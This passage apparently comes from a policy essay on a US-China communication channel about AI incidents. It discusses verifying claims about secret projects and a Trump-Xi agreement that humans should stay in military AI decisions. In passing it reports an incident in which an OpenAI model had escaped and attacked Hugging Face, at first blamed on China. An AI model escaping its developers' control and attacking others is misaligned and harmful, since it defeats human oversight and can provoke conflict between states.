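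The channel would be most useful after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, in which the victim at first suspected China. But the American government can only tell Beijing what it knows, and in that case it apparently didn't know that an OpenAI model had escaped. A government that wants to use the channel to prevent a mistaken attack therefore needs a way to find out quickly what its own companies' internal models are doing.

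The channel can do less about a suspected secret project. If China asked whether an American company had a much stronger model, Washington could say no either way, and Beijing could not check the answer. A denial would be more credible if inspectors could confirm it, but the governments have not announced any inspections.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He still wanted American companies to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement could reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but it would not have prevented the invasion of Iraq, which people decided on after months of discussion.
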